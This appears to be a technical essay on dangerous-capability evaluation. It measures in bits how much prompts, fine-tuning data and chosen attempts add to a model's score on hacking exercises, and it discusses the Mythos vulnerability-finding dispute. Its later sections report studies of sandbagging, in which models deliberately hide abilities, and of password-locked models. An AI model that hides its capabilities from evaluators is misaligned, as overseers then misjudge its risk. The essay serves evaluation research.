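A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit on average, and usually much less. If 5% of attempts pass, the average is 0.29 bits, so the model could have learned at most about 2,900 bits from the checker over 10,000 verdicts. But anyone with the same checker, starting weights and training program can reproduce those verdicts. If the evaluator has declared that these three things don't count, the only bits left to count are those that specify the settings and the random seed.

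An evaluator can measure how far training moved the model by estimating how many attempts the original model would have needed to succeed. The checker's bits are a poor measure of this. If training raises the success rate from one in a million to one in two, success becomes 500,000 times as likely, a gain of about 19 bits. An attacker who needs one working exploit could skip the training and run the original model about a million times, but one who needs thousands of exploits would probably prefer to train the model once.

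### Why classical information theory gives computation no credit

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues discuss this problem in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), using the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short. Yet it became better than any human player, and its weights take up megabytes.

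Kolmogorov complexity does not count any of this as new information. For any program f and input x,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. Suppose the rules of chess, the learning algorithm and the random seed come to 100,000 bits in total. The trained weights then have a complexity of at most about 100,000 bits, however large the file is, because a short program can regenerate them by running the training again. Shannon's information theory has a similar rule, that a deterministic process can't increase entropy. Both theories assume that computation is free, but AlphaZero's training took thousands of hours on specialised chips.

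Finzi and colleagues therefore put a time limit on the observer. Among all programs that run within time T, they look for the program P that minimises

|P| + average of log2( 1/P(X) )

where |P| is the program's length and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. This is the two-part description length from earlier with a deadline added. The length of the best program is the data's **epiplexity**, the structure that an observer with limited time can learn. The other term is the part that still looks random to that observer.

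An experiment with cellular automata, rows of cells that update according to their neighbours, shows the difference. There are 256 simple rules for such a row, so each takes only 8 bits to name, but applying three of them produced very different amounts of learnable structure. The researchers applied each rule 48 times to a random row of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the result. With rule 15, the models soon predicted it perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the results had high entropy but almost no epiplexity. With rule 54, they kept improving as they trained, and the epiplexity was high.

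A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area under the training curve and above the final loss when a network is trained from scratch. EDL uses the same area but starts from a pre-trained model. Epiplexity counts all the structure a model learns, whether or not it is relevant to a particular task. It can therefore explain how a model could gain a lot from a checker and computing time, but not how much of that gain is useful for hacking.

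### Search cost and speed-up

For a task with a checker, the evaluator can measure the search directly. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, define F(t) as the probability that the model finds an accepted answer within t steps. Someone who stops and restarts the model every t steps needs 1/F(t) runs on average, or about t/F(t) steps in total. The search cost is the smallest total over all possible cut-offs:

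search cost = minimum over t of t / F(t)

With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Steps before a restart, t | Chance of success, F(t) | Expected steps, t/F(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 25% | 400,000 |

The best of these cut-offs is 1,000 steps. Longer runs succeed more often, but not by enough to justify the extra time. An attacker who doesn't know F(t) can follow a standard schedule of short and long runs, which takes only a logarithmic factor longer than the optimum.

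Search cost suits safety testing better than the median that Pass uses for prompt value, because it reflects rare successes. If a hint raises the share of successful runs from almost zero to 5%, the search cost falls to at most 20 runs' worth of steps. Pass objects that the search cost may depend on successes too rare to observe. If 1,000 runs all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. At that limit, an attacker might need as few as 330 runs. Pass also relates the two measures. For each fraction δ of the runs, he takes the complexity at that point in the distribution and adds log2(1/δ) bits for rarity, which is 4.3 bits for the best 5% of runs. The smallest total is the logarithm of the search cost.

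Achille and Soatto's main theorem connects search to information. Take one particular line of reasoning that reaches the answer in T steps, and suppose the model follows it with probability q. Finding it by search takes about T/q steps. If help raises the probability to q′, the search takes about T/q′ steps, so T cancels in the ratio and

log2(speed-up) = log2(q′/q) = log2(1/q) − log2(1/q′)

The right-hand side is the number of bits of information the help provides about that line of reasoning, so the logarithm of the speed-up equals that information. A complete plan raises q′ to 1 and removes the search, leaving only the T steps to carry out. The same equation covers prompts, training data and retrieved documents. But it holds only for one fixed line of reasoning, so a hint that reveals a shorter one can save more time than its bits indicate.

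Achille and Soatto also warn that a system with a checker and unlimited time can solve any checkable task by brute force, without learning anything. At a million codes a second, a program would try every possible code for a hacking exercise in under 13 days. The evaluator therefore has to state the number of attempts and the computing budget along with the score.

### Pointing to one function among 65,536

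Suppose a large program has 65,536 functions, one of which contains a flaw. Since 65,536 is 2^16, naming that function takes 16 bits, about as many as one random token. If the model would otherwise check the functions one at a time, telling it which one is flawed could save up to 65,536 inspections, or about half that on average. But if the model can already narrow the search to 64 suspicious functions, the hint saves at most 64 inspections. The hint then supplies only 6 bits that the model lacked, because the model could have supplied the other 10.

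A dispute in 2026 concerned the value of such a pointer. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that it credited with finding thousands of unknown software flaws. Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could reproduce much of the analysis of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a rival system and argues that the software and expertise around a model matter more than the model. In one test, all eight models found the flaw, but results on a subtler flaw ranged from explaining it fully to declaring the code safe.

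Fort had isolated the relevant code before testing the small models, and stated that the tests didn't show them finding flaws on their own. Critics thought isolating the code removed the hardest part of the task. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the small models received the location, detailed context and hints. One of the showcased flaws turned up in a search of a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in dominicq's discussion thread, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Selecting it from the thousand afterwards supplies up to 10 bits of information.

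Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* compares the two conditions on a small scale. When the best open model had to pick out the right function from a larger piece of code, it succeeded in one of eight attempts. When it saw only that function, six of its eight attempts matched the best frontier models. Eight attempts are too few for a precise figure, but they suggest that much of the model's success came from being shown where to look. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), from the blog *I've done some things*, describes a better design for measuring this. It takes nine flaws that several models can identify when someone points to them, then tests whether models can find them without the pointer.

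Fort answers the haystack objection by arguing that cheap models can look everywhere. The smallest model tested cost $0.11 per million tokens, so it could read all 65,536 functions for about $7 if each were 1,000 tokens long. A few lines of code that loop over the functions would then replace the 16-bit pointer to the right one.

This works only if the model can also recognise sound code. When Fort's team showed six models the corrected version of a flawed function, only one was right in all three runs, and most of the others still reported a flaw. A program that always answers "flawed" would get full marks on a test that contains only flawed code. A model that catches the real flaw but also raises false alarms on 5% of sound functions would supply 4.3 of the 16 bits and leave about 3,280 candidates. At ten minutes each, an expert would need about 550 hours to check them all.

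Frontier models raise false alarms too. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw a false positive rate of about 30% when it tested Mythos and two other models, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell as the company trained the model on the systems it was searching. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says the public has seen a "highlight reel" without learning how often Mythos wrongly flagged code. Outsiders cannot calculate how much the selection added without knowing the number of failures.

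The dispute therefore involves two claims. Small models could often explain a flaw after someone had found it, so the explanation needed little from the frontier model. Whether they could have found the flaw depends on what it takes to supply the 16 bits, which may be a few dollars of computing or months of an expert's time.

### Finding a prompt and copying it

The number of bits in a prompt measures how much information someone needs to copy it, but finding the prompt can take far more effort. Suppose a team tries a million prompts at 10 cents each, and only one works, a 60-bit phrase. The search cost $100,000, but once someone posts the phrase online, anyone can use it without paying for the search.

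The bits also show that the team didn't search blindly. A choice among a million prompts adds at most 20 bits. If the team had sampled the candidates at random from the model, the chance of getting a particular 60-bit phrase would have been about one in 2^40. Unless many other phrases would have worked equally well, the team must have known roughly what to try, and that knowledge accounts for the other 40 bits or so.

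A large file can also be hard to produce and easy to copy. The 640-million-bit adapter from the fine-tuning example is an 80-megabyte file, which takes seconds to download even if training it took months. The evaluator should therefore report how many candidates the team tried and what resources the search used, as well as the length of the winning prompt or adapter. Others would have to do their own search while the prompt or adapter stays secret, but after a leak they would only need to copy it.

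### How choosing the best prompt inflates a score

Suppose the evaluator tries 64 prompts on the 100 hacking exercises and reports the highest score. Some prompts will score well partly by chance on those particular exercises, and picking the highest score favours them. The reported score is then too high on average, even if each individual measurement was unbiased.

A short derivation gives the maximum average inflation. Let Xᵢ be the measured score of prompt i minus its true score, and M the largest of the 64 errors. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, limits how often an average over 100 independent exercises can stray far from its true value. For any positive number λ, it gives

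average of e^(λXᵢ) ≤ e^(λ²/800)

Since e^(λM) is one of the 64 terms e^(λXᵢ), it can't exceed their sum, so its average is at most 64 × e^(λ²/800). The average of an exponential is also at least the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ therefore gives

average of M ≤ (ln 64)/λ + λ/800

The right-hand side is smallest when λ is about 58, where it equals

√( ln 64 / 200 ) ≈ 0.144

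On average, the winning score is too high by at most about 14 percentage points. For m prompts and n exercises, the bound is √(ln m / (2n)), so it grows with the number of selection bits and shrinks with the number of exercises.

The actual inflation can come close to this bound. If all 64 prompts have a true score of 50% and their errors are independent, the best will score about 62% on average. The model would then usually pass the 60% mark, even though no prompt's true score reaches it. In practice the same exercises are likely to be hard with every prompt, which makes the scores rise and fall together and reduces the inflation. The bound holds whether or not the errors are independent, but only if the evaluator wrote all 64 prompts before seeing any scores. An evaluator who keeps rewriting a prompt after seeing where it failed is choosing from a much larger set.

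An evaluator can keep the winning prompt's luck out of its score by choosing the prompt on one set of exercises and scoring it on 100 fresh ones. Only the ordinary sampling error then remains, up to about 10 points either way. An evaluator who used the same exercises for both steps would need 832 of them to bring the bound on that luck down to 5 points. The model can still have 16 attempts at each fresh exercise if a public checker picks the winning attempt, because an attacker could do the same.

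## Adding up the parts and dividing the credit

The evaluator in the hacking test now has a figure for each kind of help: 800 bits for the prompt, 4,800 for the training data and at most 400 for the choice among attempts. Adding them makes sense only if each is the length of one part of a single description. A program that uses the model can be that description, since it can contain a prompt, a set of examples or an adapter.

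### Three kinds of program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues build a different program for each kind of help:

- A prompt program carries a compressed prompt. It decompresses the prompt with the model, puts it in front of each question and runs the model on the result.
- A data program carries compressed training examples, and it decompresses them and trains the model on them before answering anything.
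- An adapter program carries the finished extra weights and adds them to the model.

A program's length doesn't include the work of finding it, so an adapter trained on 395,000 examples adds only the bits needed to store the adapter. The shortest known program that reaches the target score gives the best upper bound on C(T_δ | θ).

The researchers then plot each program's length against its score. They discard a program if another one is shorter without scoring lower, or scores higher without being longer. The remaining points form a curve that shows the best score found for each length. If b bits are enough to reach a score of δ, they call the model "(b, δ)-adaptable".

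### The curve for three models

They drew this curve for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo3, starting from checkpoints that had finished only the main stage of pre-training. The tasks were the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules that software can check, such as writing only in lowercase. They also varied the amount of help, for example by training the data programs on anything from 8 examples to the full dataset.

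Without help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long (about 1.2 million bits, the size of a single image file) raised it another six percentage points, to 78.4%, and even the longest programs did not improve much on that.

In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score from 22.63 to 34.43. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Following instructions took far more help, with all three models needing slightly over 10 million bits to reach their best scores.

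The shortest programs consist mostly of the script. If the mathematics and translation programs were prompt programs, as their length suggests, the script took up 3,704 bits of each, and the compressed prompt took up only 654 bits for mathematics and 288 for translation.

Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training data at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest. An evaluator who tries only one method can therefore miss most of the curve. Other researchers had trained only a model's output layer, found that this was not enough for mathematical reasoning, and concluded that fine-tuning on such tasks is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs using this method were far from the curve, because other methods scored higher with fewer bits.

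### How much shorter the programs could be

Every point on the curve is an upper bound, and a new training method can lower it a lot. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an adapter of 120 parameters, or 1,920 bits, which took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 95% on GSM8K. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 84% with the same number of parameters. These results aren't directly comparable with the Olmo3 results, because the Qwen model had already had post-training and the 1,920 bits don't include the script, but they show that adapters don't have to be at the long end of the curve.

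Supervised training may need larger adapters than reinforcement learning because it also stores details the task doesn't require. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with both methods. At equal accuracy, supervised training had stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. When they hid two-digit secrets in the training answers, supervised training stored 92% of the secrets' bits and reinforcement learning stored none. The model rarely or never produced the secrets in its own attempts, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward.

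Morris and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score. A length measured on a small model may therefore overstate how much help a larger one needs, although these experiments covered only mathematics.

Some of the longest programs could be much shorter even without a new training method. SmolLM3's mathematics score kept rising until the program reached 5 × 10^10 bits, about the size of the model's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. A program that instead contained the training data, about 3 × 10^7 bits, and repeated the training would be more than a thousand times shorter.

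Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried combining methods in one program, which contained a few batches of examples and numbers that set how strongly each batch changed each layer of the model. After extensive experiments, the program hadn't clearly improved the curve. They don't know whether the curve was already close to the true minimum or the combination was poor.

### What each stage of training contributed

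To see what pre-training had added, they ran the same methods on models with random weights. Olmo3-7B's best score in mathematics was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pre-trained weights. For following instructions, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The training examples were the same, so they can't alone explain the difference. This is good evidence that these methods depend on what is already in the weights, although someone might still find a better short program that doesn't need the pre-trained weights.

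Post-training raised the best scores further. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in following instructions. Post-training had a larger effect on the program length needed to reach the best score. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for following instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further improvement on either task.

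This looks like a latent ability becoming easy to reach, but the post-training data included the training data for both tasks, which may explain part of the drop. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by adding comparisons on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Either way, the post-trained model needs less help, which is what matters to someone who has the model.

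### The total for the hacking test

The help in the hacking test comes to

800 + 4,800 + 400 = 6,000 bits.

A pass requires 60 correct codes, which take 2,400 bits, and the prompt and examples are long enough to contain all of them. The test is therefore too small to show that the model contributed anything, unless the evaluator fixed the prompt and examples before anyone selected the exercises.

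An evaluator who didn't fix the help in advance needs a larger test. Each additional exercise adds 0.6 × 40 = 24 bits of required answers but only 4 bits of selection, while the prompt and training data stay at 5,600 bits. With n exercises, the help is too small to contain the answers if

24n > 5,600 + 4n, or n > 280.

Using more than 280 exercises rules out a complete list of answers in the prompt, but not a partial one. A model that can solve half of 300 exercises without being given the codes needs the codes for only 30 more to pass, which take 1,200 bits. The evaluator may also have adjusted the prompt to suit the exercises without copying any codes.

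*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) gives a bound that covers all of these cases. If k bits describe a system, its score on N test items is unlikely to exceed its true score by more than a constant times √(k/N). The earlier bound for choosing the best of 64 prompts has the same form, with k = 6. For 5,600 bits and 100 exercises, that formula gives a limit of about 440 percentage points, which is uninformative because a score can't be more than 100 points too high. Lowering the limit to 10 points would take about 194,000 exercises.

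Arora and Zhang solve this by counting only the bits needed to describe a model to an imaginary expert who fell asleep when the test was created and knows everything discovered by then but nothing discovered since. By this count, describing ResNet-152, an image classifier with tens of millions of parameters, takes 426 bits if the expert already knows the methods of an earlier classifier, AlexNet. ResNet-152's error rate on 50,000 test images was 4.49%, and the bound puts its true error rate at no more than 7.39%.

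In the hacking test, the expert would already know any help that the evaluator had finalized before the exercises existed, so that help counts as zero bits for this purpose, however long it is. Only later changes count. Even a 10-bit change could inflate the score on 100 exercises by about 19 points, so the evaluator shouldn't make even small corrections after seeing the results.

The 6,000 bits measure the help given in this one test, but a program for new exercises can't include choices the evaluator made with an answer key. If a public checker picked the attempts, the 60% score applies to a program of about 5,600 bits plus a few lines of code to run the checker. If the evaluator used an answer key, only the single-attempt score applies to that program.

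The evaluator can also draw a curve by removing parts of the help and repeating the test. With a public checker and invented scores, the results might be these:

| Help | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 4% |
| Prompt | 800 bits | 35% |
| Prompt and 10 examples | 2,300 bits | 57% |
| 40 examples, no prompt | 4,800 bits | 52% |
| Prompt and 40 examples | 5,600 bits | 62% |

The 40 examples without the prompt are not on the curve, because the prompt and 10 examples do better with less than half the bits. In the table, the model needs at most 2,300 bits of help to reach 55%, but the best bound for reaching 60% is 5,600 bits.

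### Avoiding double counting

Several of the figures from earlier measurements overlap, so the evaluator shouldn't add them all together:

- The training data and the adapter describe the same change to the model. Only the shorter description belongs in the total, which here means 4,800 bits of data and not 640 million bits of adapter.
- The 600 bits of excess description length are already part of those 4,800 bits.
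- If the evaluator picked the prompt from 64 candidates, the 6 bits for that choice don't go on top of the 800, because the text of the prompt already identifies the winner. The choice still matters when estimating how much luck inflated the score.
- Keeping the best of 16 attempts adds up to 4 bits per exercise as a choice, or 4 bits as extra computation under Levin's measure, but not both.

When a prompt and a set of examples contain the same advice, the program can also train the model on the examples first and then use the trained model to decompress the prompt. If the prompt then takes 500 bits instead of 800, the total falls from 5,600 to 5,300. Using the trained model is valid here because the total already includes the training data, but it would not be valid for reporting the prompt's length by itself.

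### A lock and a key

The total measures how much help the evaluator supplied, but not what share of the result is due to the model. The evaluator can't find that share by measuring the model's and the prompt's contributions separately if the two are useful only together.

Suppose the weights contain an encrypted file of 1,000 random bits and the prompt contains the key, another 1,000 random bits. The answer has a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Someone with only the file or only the key knows nothing about the answer, because every possible answer is equally likely. Someone with both needs almost no additional bits to specify the answer.

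The file and the key each contribute 0 bits alone, but together they contribute 1,000 bits. Information theorists call this synergy. Whichever we credit first gets nothing, and the other gets all 1,000 bits.

A less extreme case has the same problem. Suppose a task takes 1,000 bits from scratch, 100 given the model, 950 given the prompt and none given both. If we count the model first, it gets credit for 900 bits and the prompt for the remaining 100. If we count the prompt first, it gets credit for 50 bits and the model for the remaining 950. The two answers differ by 50 bits because the prompt saves 100 bits for someone who has the model but only 50 for someone who doesn't.

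### Averaging over the orders

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. In the last example, the model gets (900 + 950)/2 = 925 bits and the prompt gets (100 + 50)/2 = 75. The shares always add up to the total, and interchangeable contributors get equal shares.

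But the average can hide important differences. The table also includes a case in which the prompt repeats information the model already contains in full. In every case, the model and the prompt together contain everything needed.

| Case | Bits missing with neither | With the model only | With the prompt only | Model's credit, counted first | Model's credit, counted second | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
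| Ordinary prompt | 1,000 | 100 | 950 | 900 | 950 | 925 |
| Lock and key | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Duplicate | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

The model gets 500 bits of credit in both the lock-and-key case and the duplicate case. But an attacker who obtains the model has none of the 1,000 bits if the model contains only the locked file, and all of them if it duplicates the prompt.

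The Shapley average also depends on how the evaluator divides up the help. Suppose the evaluator splits the key into two strings that are both necessary and counts them as separate contributors. The file in the weights is now one of three equally necessary parts, so its credit falls from 500 bits to 333, even though the model and the total help haven't changed. A company could therefore make its model look less capable by listing the evaluator's help as many small items.

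*Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) avoids part of this problem by crediting combinations as well as individual sources. It uses a generalised form of Shapley's method, which credits a combination only with what it adds beyond its members and smaller combinations. This method would credit all 1,000 bits to the lock and key as a pair and none to either alone. That describes the situation well, but it doesn't determine how much of the pair's credit belongs to the model.

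Partial information decomposition, a better-known approach than their method, separates information that two sources both provide from information that only one provides or that requires both. As Ay and colleagues explain, its original axioms don't determine these amounts, so researchers have proposed many competing measures. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek, 2022) studies a wide range of alternatives to Shapley's rule, including random-order values, which can weight the orders unequally. Depending on the weights, the model's credit could be anywhere from 900 to 950 bits for the ordinary prompt and from 0 to 1,000 bits for the duplicate.

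These papers divide Shannon information, which is defined for probabilities and not for program lengths. The split depends on order in the same way for both. But the evaluator has only upper bounds on program lengths, so the estimated credit may be wrong even after everyone agrees on a rule for dividing it.

### Bricks, mortar and genes

Philosophers and biologists have long argued about whether such a division means anything. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, argues that it usually doesn't. If two men both lay bricks for a wall, we can count each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't show who contributed more, even though both are in the same unit. Similarly, measuring a model and a prompt in bits lets us compare them but doesn't make their contributions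 independent.

Nobody can sensibly divide one person's height into inches from genes and inches from environment, so researchers studying human traits asked instead how much of the variation in a population each explains. The geneticist Richard Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which genes and environments are in that population, unless their effects add together.

Northcott (2006) illustrates the method in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* with an invented trial of three strains of corn and three fertilisers. Changing the fertiliser alters a plant's height by up to 60 cm, while changing the strain alters it by only 10 cm, so fertiliser seems far more important. With three similar fertilisers and three very different strains, the result could be the opposite. Likewise, an evaluator who tests three nearly identical models with very different prompts will find that the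 prompts explain nearly all the variation in the results.

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the "norm of reaction", a table that shows the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The equivalent for elicitation is a length-performance curve for each model. It shows how the model's performance changes with the amount of help it gets, and doesn't divide the credit between the model and the person eliciting the capability.

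Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, begins *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) with a case where responsibility can be divided. Gravity and electricity both accelerate a particle, and physics has a separate law for the force each produces, so we can calculate the two forces and compare them. Genes and environment have no such separate laws, and neither do a locked file and its key. Sober concludes that different sciences understand the problem of apportioning responsibility differently.

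Northcott thinks a single definition can cover all these cases. The effect of a cause is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it, holding background conditions fixed. The definition always requires a stated alternative, such as no fertiliser or a different fertiliser.

A story that Northcott takes from Sober shows why the alternative matters. Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have shot him if Holmes hadn't. Holmes's shot made the difference between life and death compared with nobody shooting, but no difference compared with Watson shooting. Similarly, how much difference a dangerous model makes depends on whether an attacker could do the same thing with another model, so an evaluator has to state the baseline.

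### The bits still missing

Lewontin's objection is a good reason to avoid claims such as "the model deserves 92.5% of the credit". An evaluator can still ask how much help someone who has the model would need. The answer is 100 bits for the ordinary prompt, 1,000 bits for the lock and key, and zero for the duplicate. These are conditional description lengths, which don't depend on how anyone divides the credit.

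The missing bits are also easier to estimate than a Shapley average. They require only an upper bound on C(T_δ | θ), which the hacking test already gives. A Shapley average requires the program lengths with and without each contributor, including the length of a program that solves the task without any pre-trained model, which nobody knows how to measure well.

Starting with the model is a choice of order, but the attacker's situation determines it, since someone who has just obtained a model still has to find the rest of the help. Another person may already have the prompt and be waiting for a model that can use it. In the ordinary case, the model reduces what that person lacks from 950 bits to none, and what someone without the prompt lacks from 1,000 bits to 100. These savings of 950 and 900 bits match the results of the two orders, but each is now the saving for a particular person, and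 the Shapley average of 925 is not the saving for either of them.

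## Checking the result with controls and hidden abilities

Experiments can check the calculated figures for the hacking test, such as the 5,600 bits of help that should also work on new exercises. If most of the ability is in the weights, the same help should do little for a model that lacks the ability, and replacing the help with irrelevant text should lower the score. Researchers developed similar controls several years ago, in a dispute over what language models learn about grammar.

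### What the model knew and what the probe learned

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property of a word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb, from a language model's internal state at that word. Probes often scored above 95%, and researchers took this as evidence that the models represented grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a powerful enough probe can learn the task from its training examples, in which case a high score reveals little about the language model.

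To measure this, they gave the probes a control task. For each word in the vocabulary, they picked one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. No language model could have learned these tags from ordinary text, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These results are for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

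| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three probes did about equally well on the real tags. But the largest also memorised most of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

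*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the tags to someone who already has the model's internal states. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that memorises a long list no longer scores as well as one that uses a simple rule.

On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores a word's context, a probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The description length, meaning the amount of data needed to send the tags, was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs for this layer, accuracy ranked the two sets of tags in the wrong order in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

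Later work showed that the choice of control matters. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, although it was the most selective probe in other tests. A random tag still depends on the word it is assigned to, and the model's internal state usually contains that word's identity, so the model may contribute to the control score too.

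The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter version. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's reasoning can help the model recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising how early a state comes. To preserve this shortcut, one set of controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes still outperform these controls. An evaluator's controls should likewise preserve any shortcut that could explain the result, such as the answer format.

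### Does the help shorten the description?

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, used description length to test whether a piece of help is useful. By their definition, it is useful if it reduces the number of bits needed to send the right answers:

L(answers | questions, help) < L(answers | questions)

They estimated both sides with prequential coding, the method behind excess description length. To check the approach, they first used help they knew to be useful. For a question about a picture, such as "Are there more cubes than spheres?", the help was the number of each. Such help shortened the description for all three types of question they tested, especially where it was enough to answer the question without the picture.

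Perez and colleagues then studied HotpotQA, a set of questions that should require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Researchers disagreed about whether breaking these questions into smaller ones helped. Every method of breaking them up shortened the description, and perfect information about which paragraphs mattered shortened it most. The benefit was small once a model had trained on all the data, which they think partly explains why studies that looked only at final accuracy had found little benefit. An evaluator who compares only final scores could miss useful help for the same reason.

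However, the inequality doesn't include the bits in the help itself, so the evaluator still has to add them, as in the two-part description length.

### Giving the same help to another model

The simplest check on the hacking result is to give the same prompt, examples and number of attempts to a weaker model. The evaluator should test both models without the help too, since the four scores together reveal more than any one of them. Some invented results show what to look for:

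| Stronger model alone | Stronger model with help | Weaker model alone | Weaker model with help | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 62% | 1% | 60% | The help supplied most of what the task needs |
| 4% | 62% | 1% | 3% | The stronger model has something that the weaker one lacks |
| 60% | 62% | 1% | 3% | The stronger model barely needed the help |

The extreme version of this control is a model with random weights. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues gave such a model the same training examples, it scored close to zero in mathematics.

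The second row is the easiest to misread. The weaker model may have failed because the evaluator tuned the prompt to the stronger one, and the shortest prompts often don't transfer between models. The evaluator can test this by looking for the best prompt of the same length for the weaker model. The weaker model may also be unable to follow long instructions that contain the whole method, which the evaluator can test by checking how many bits the help contains.

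### Replacing the help or removing part of it

A prompt can raise a score without supplying any relevant information. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which testers tried to identify which models were hiding an ability. They tried many prompts, including Bible verses. Many prompts, including apparently unrelated ones, raised the scores of harmless models at least as much as the scores of models that were hiding something.

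The score without a prompt is therefore a poor baseline. Suppose the hacking model solves 4% of the exercises with no prompt, 12% with 800 bits of irrelevant text and 35% with the real 800-bit prompt. The prompt's content then accounts for 23 of the 31 points gained. The two texts should have the same number of bits as well as the same number of words.

One irrelevant text isn't enough as a control, since it might help or hurt by chance. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues used a more careful design in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). They switched off selected attention heads, components that combine information from different words, in models instructed to underperform. They compared the effect with that of switching off equally large random sets of heads. Some sets came from anywhere in the model, some from the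 same layers as the selected heads, and some had a similar number of connections. In all four models, switching off the selected heads recovered more of the hidden performance than the average for each kind of control, with 20 sets of each kind. To test a prompt, the evaluator could similarly compare it with unrelated text, general text about computer security, and text in the same format that explains the wrong method.

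Fine-tuning also needs a control. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models on poor answers like those the models already gave, and scores still rose slightly on two of four tasks. Some of the gain from training on good answers may therefore come from the training itself rather than the quality of the answers.

Removing one kind of help at a time can mislead the evaluator when two kinds overlap. If the prompt and the 40 examples explain the same method, removing either one may not change the score, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The hacking test has three kinds of help (the prompt, the examples and the extra attempts), so there are eight combinations to test. For each combination with examples, the evaluator should fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, since a model trained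 with the prompt may do badly without it only because the input is unfamiliar.

### Changing the person

If a security expert elicited the hacking result, the evaluator can repeat the test with novices. A large drop would mean that the expert supplied something that isn't in the written record, such as recognising a wrong answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on computer-based biology tasks. The 57 novices worked with or without language models, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without models on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice. In those cases the person's contribution was negative, and the novices were evidently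 not getting the best out of the models.

The study didn't include experts with access to the models, so it can't show how much an expert would add. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says evaluations should report AI's benefit separately for different user groups. Well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they can already do more without a model.

### A randomised trial

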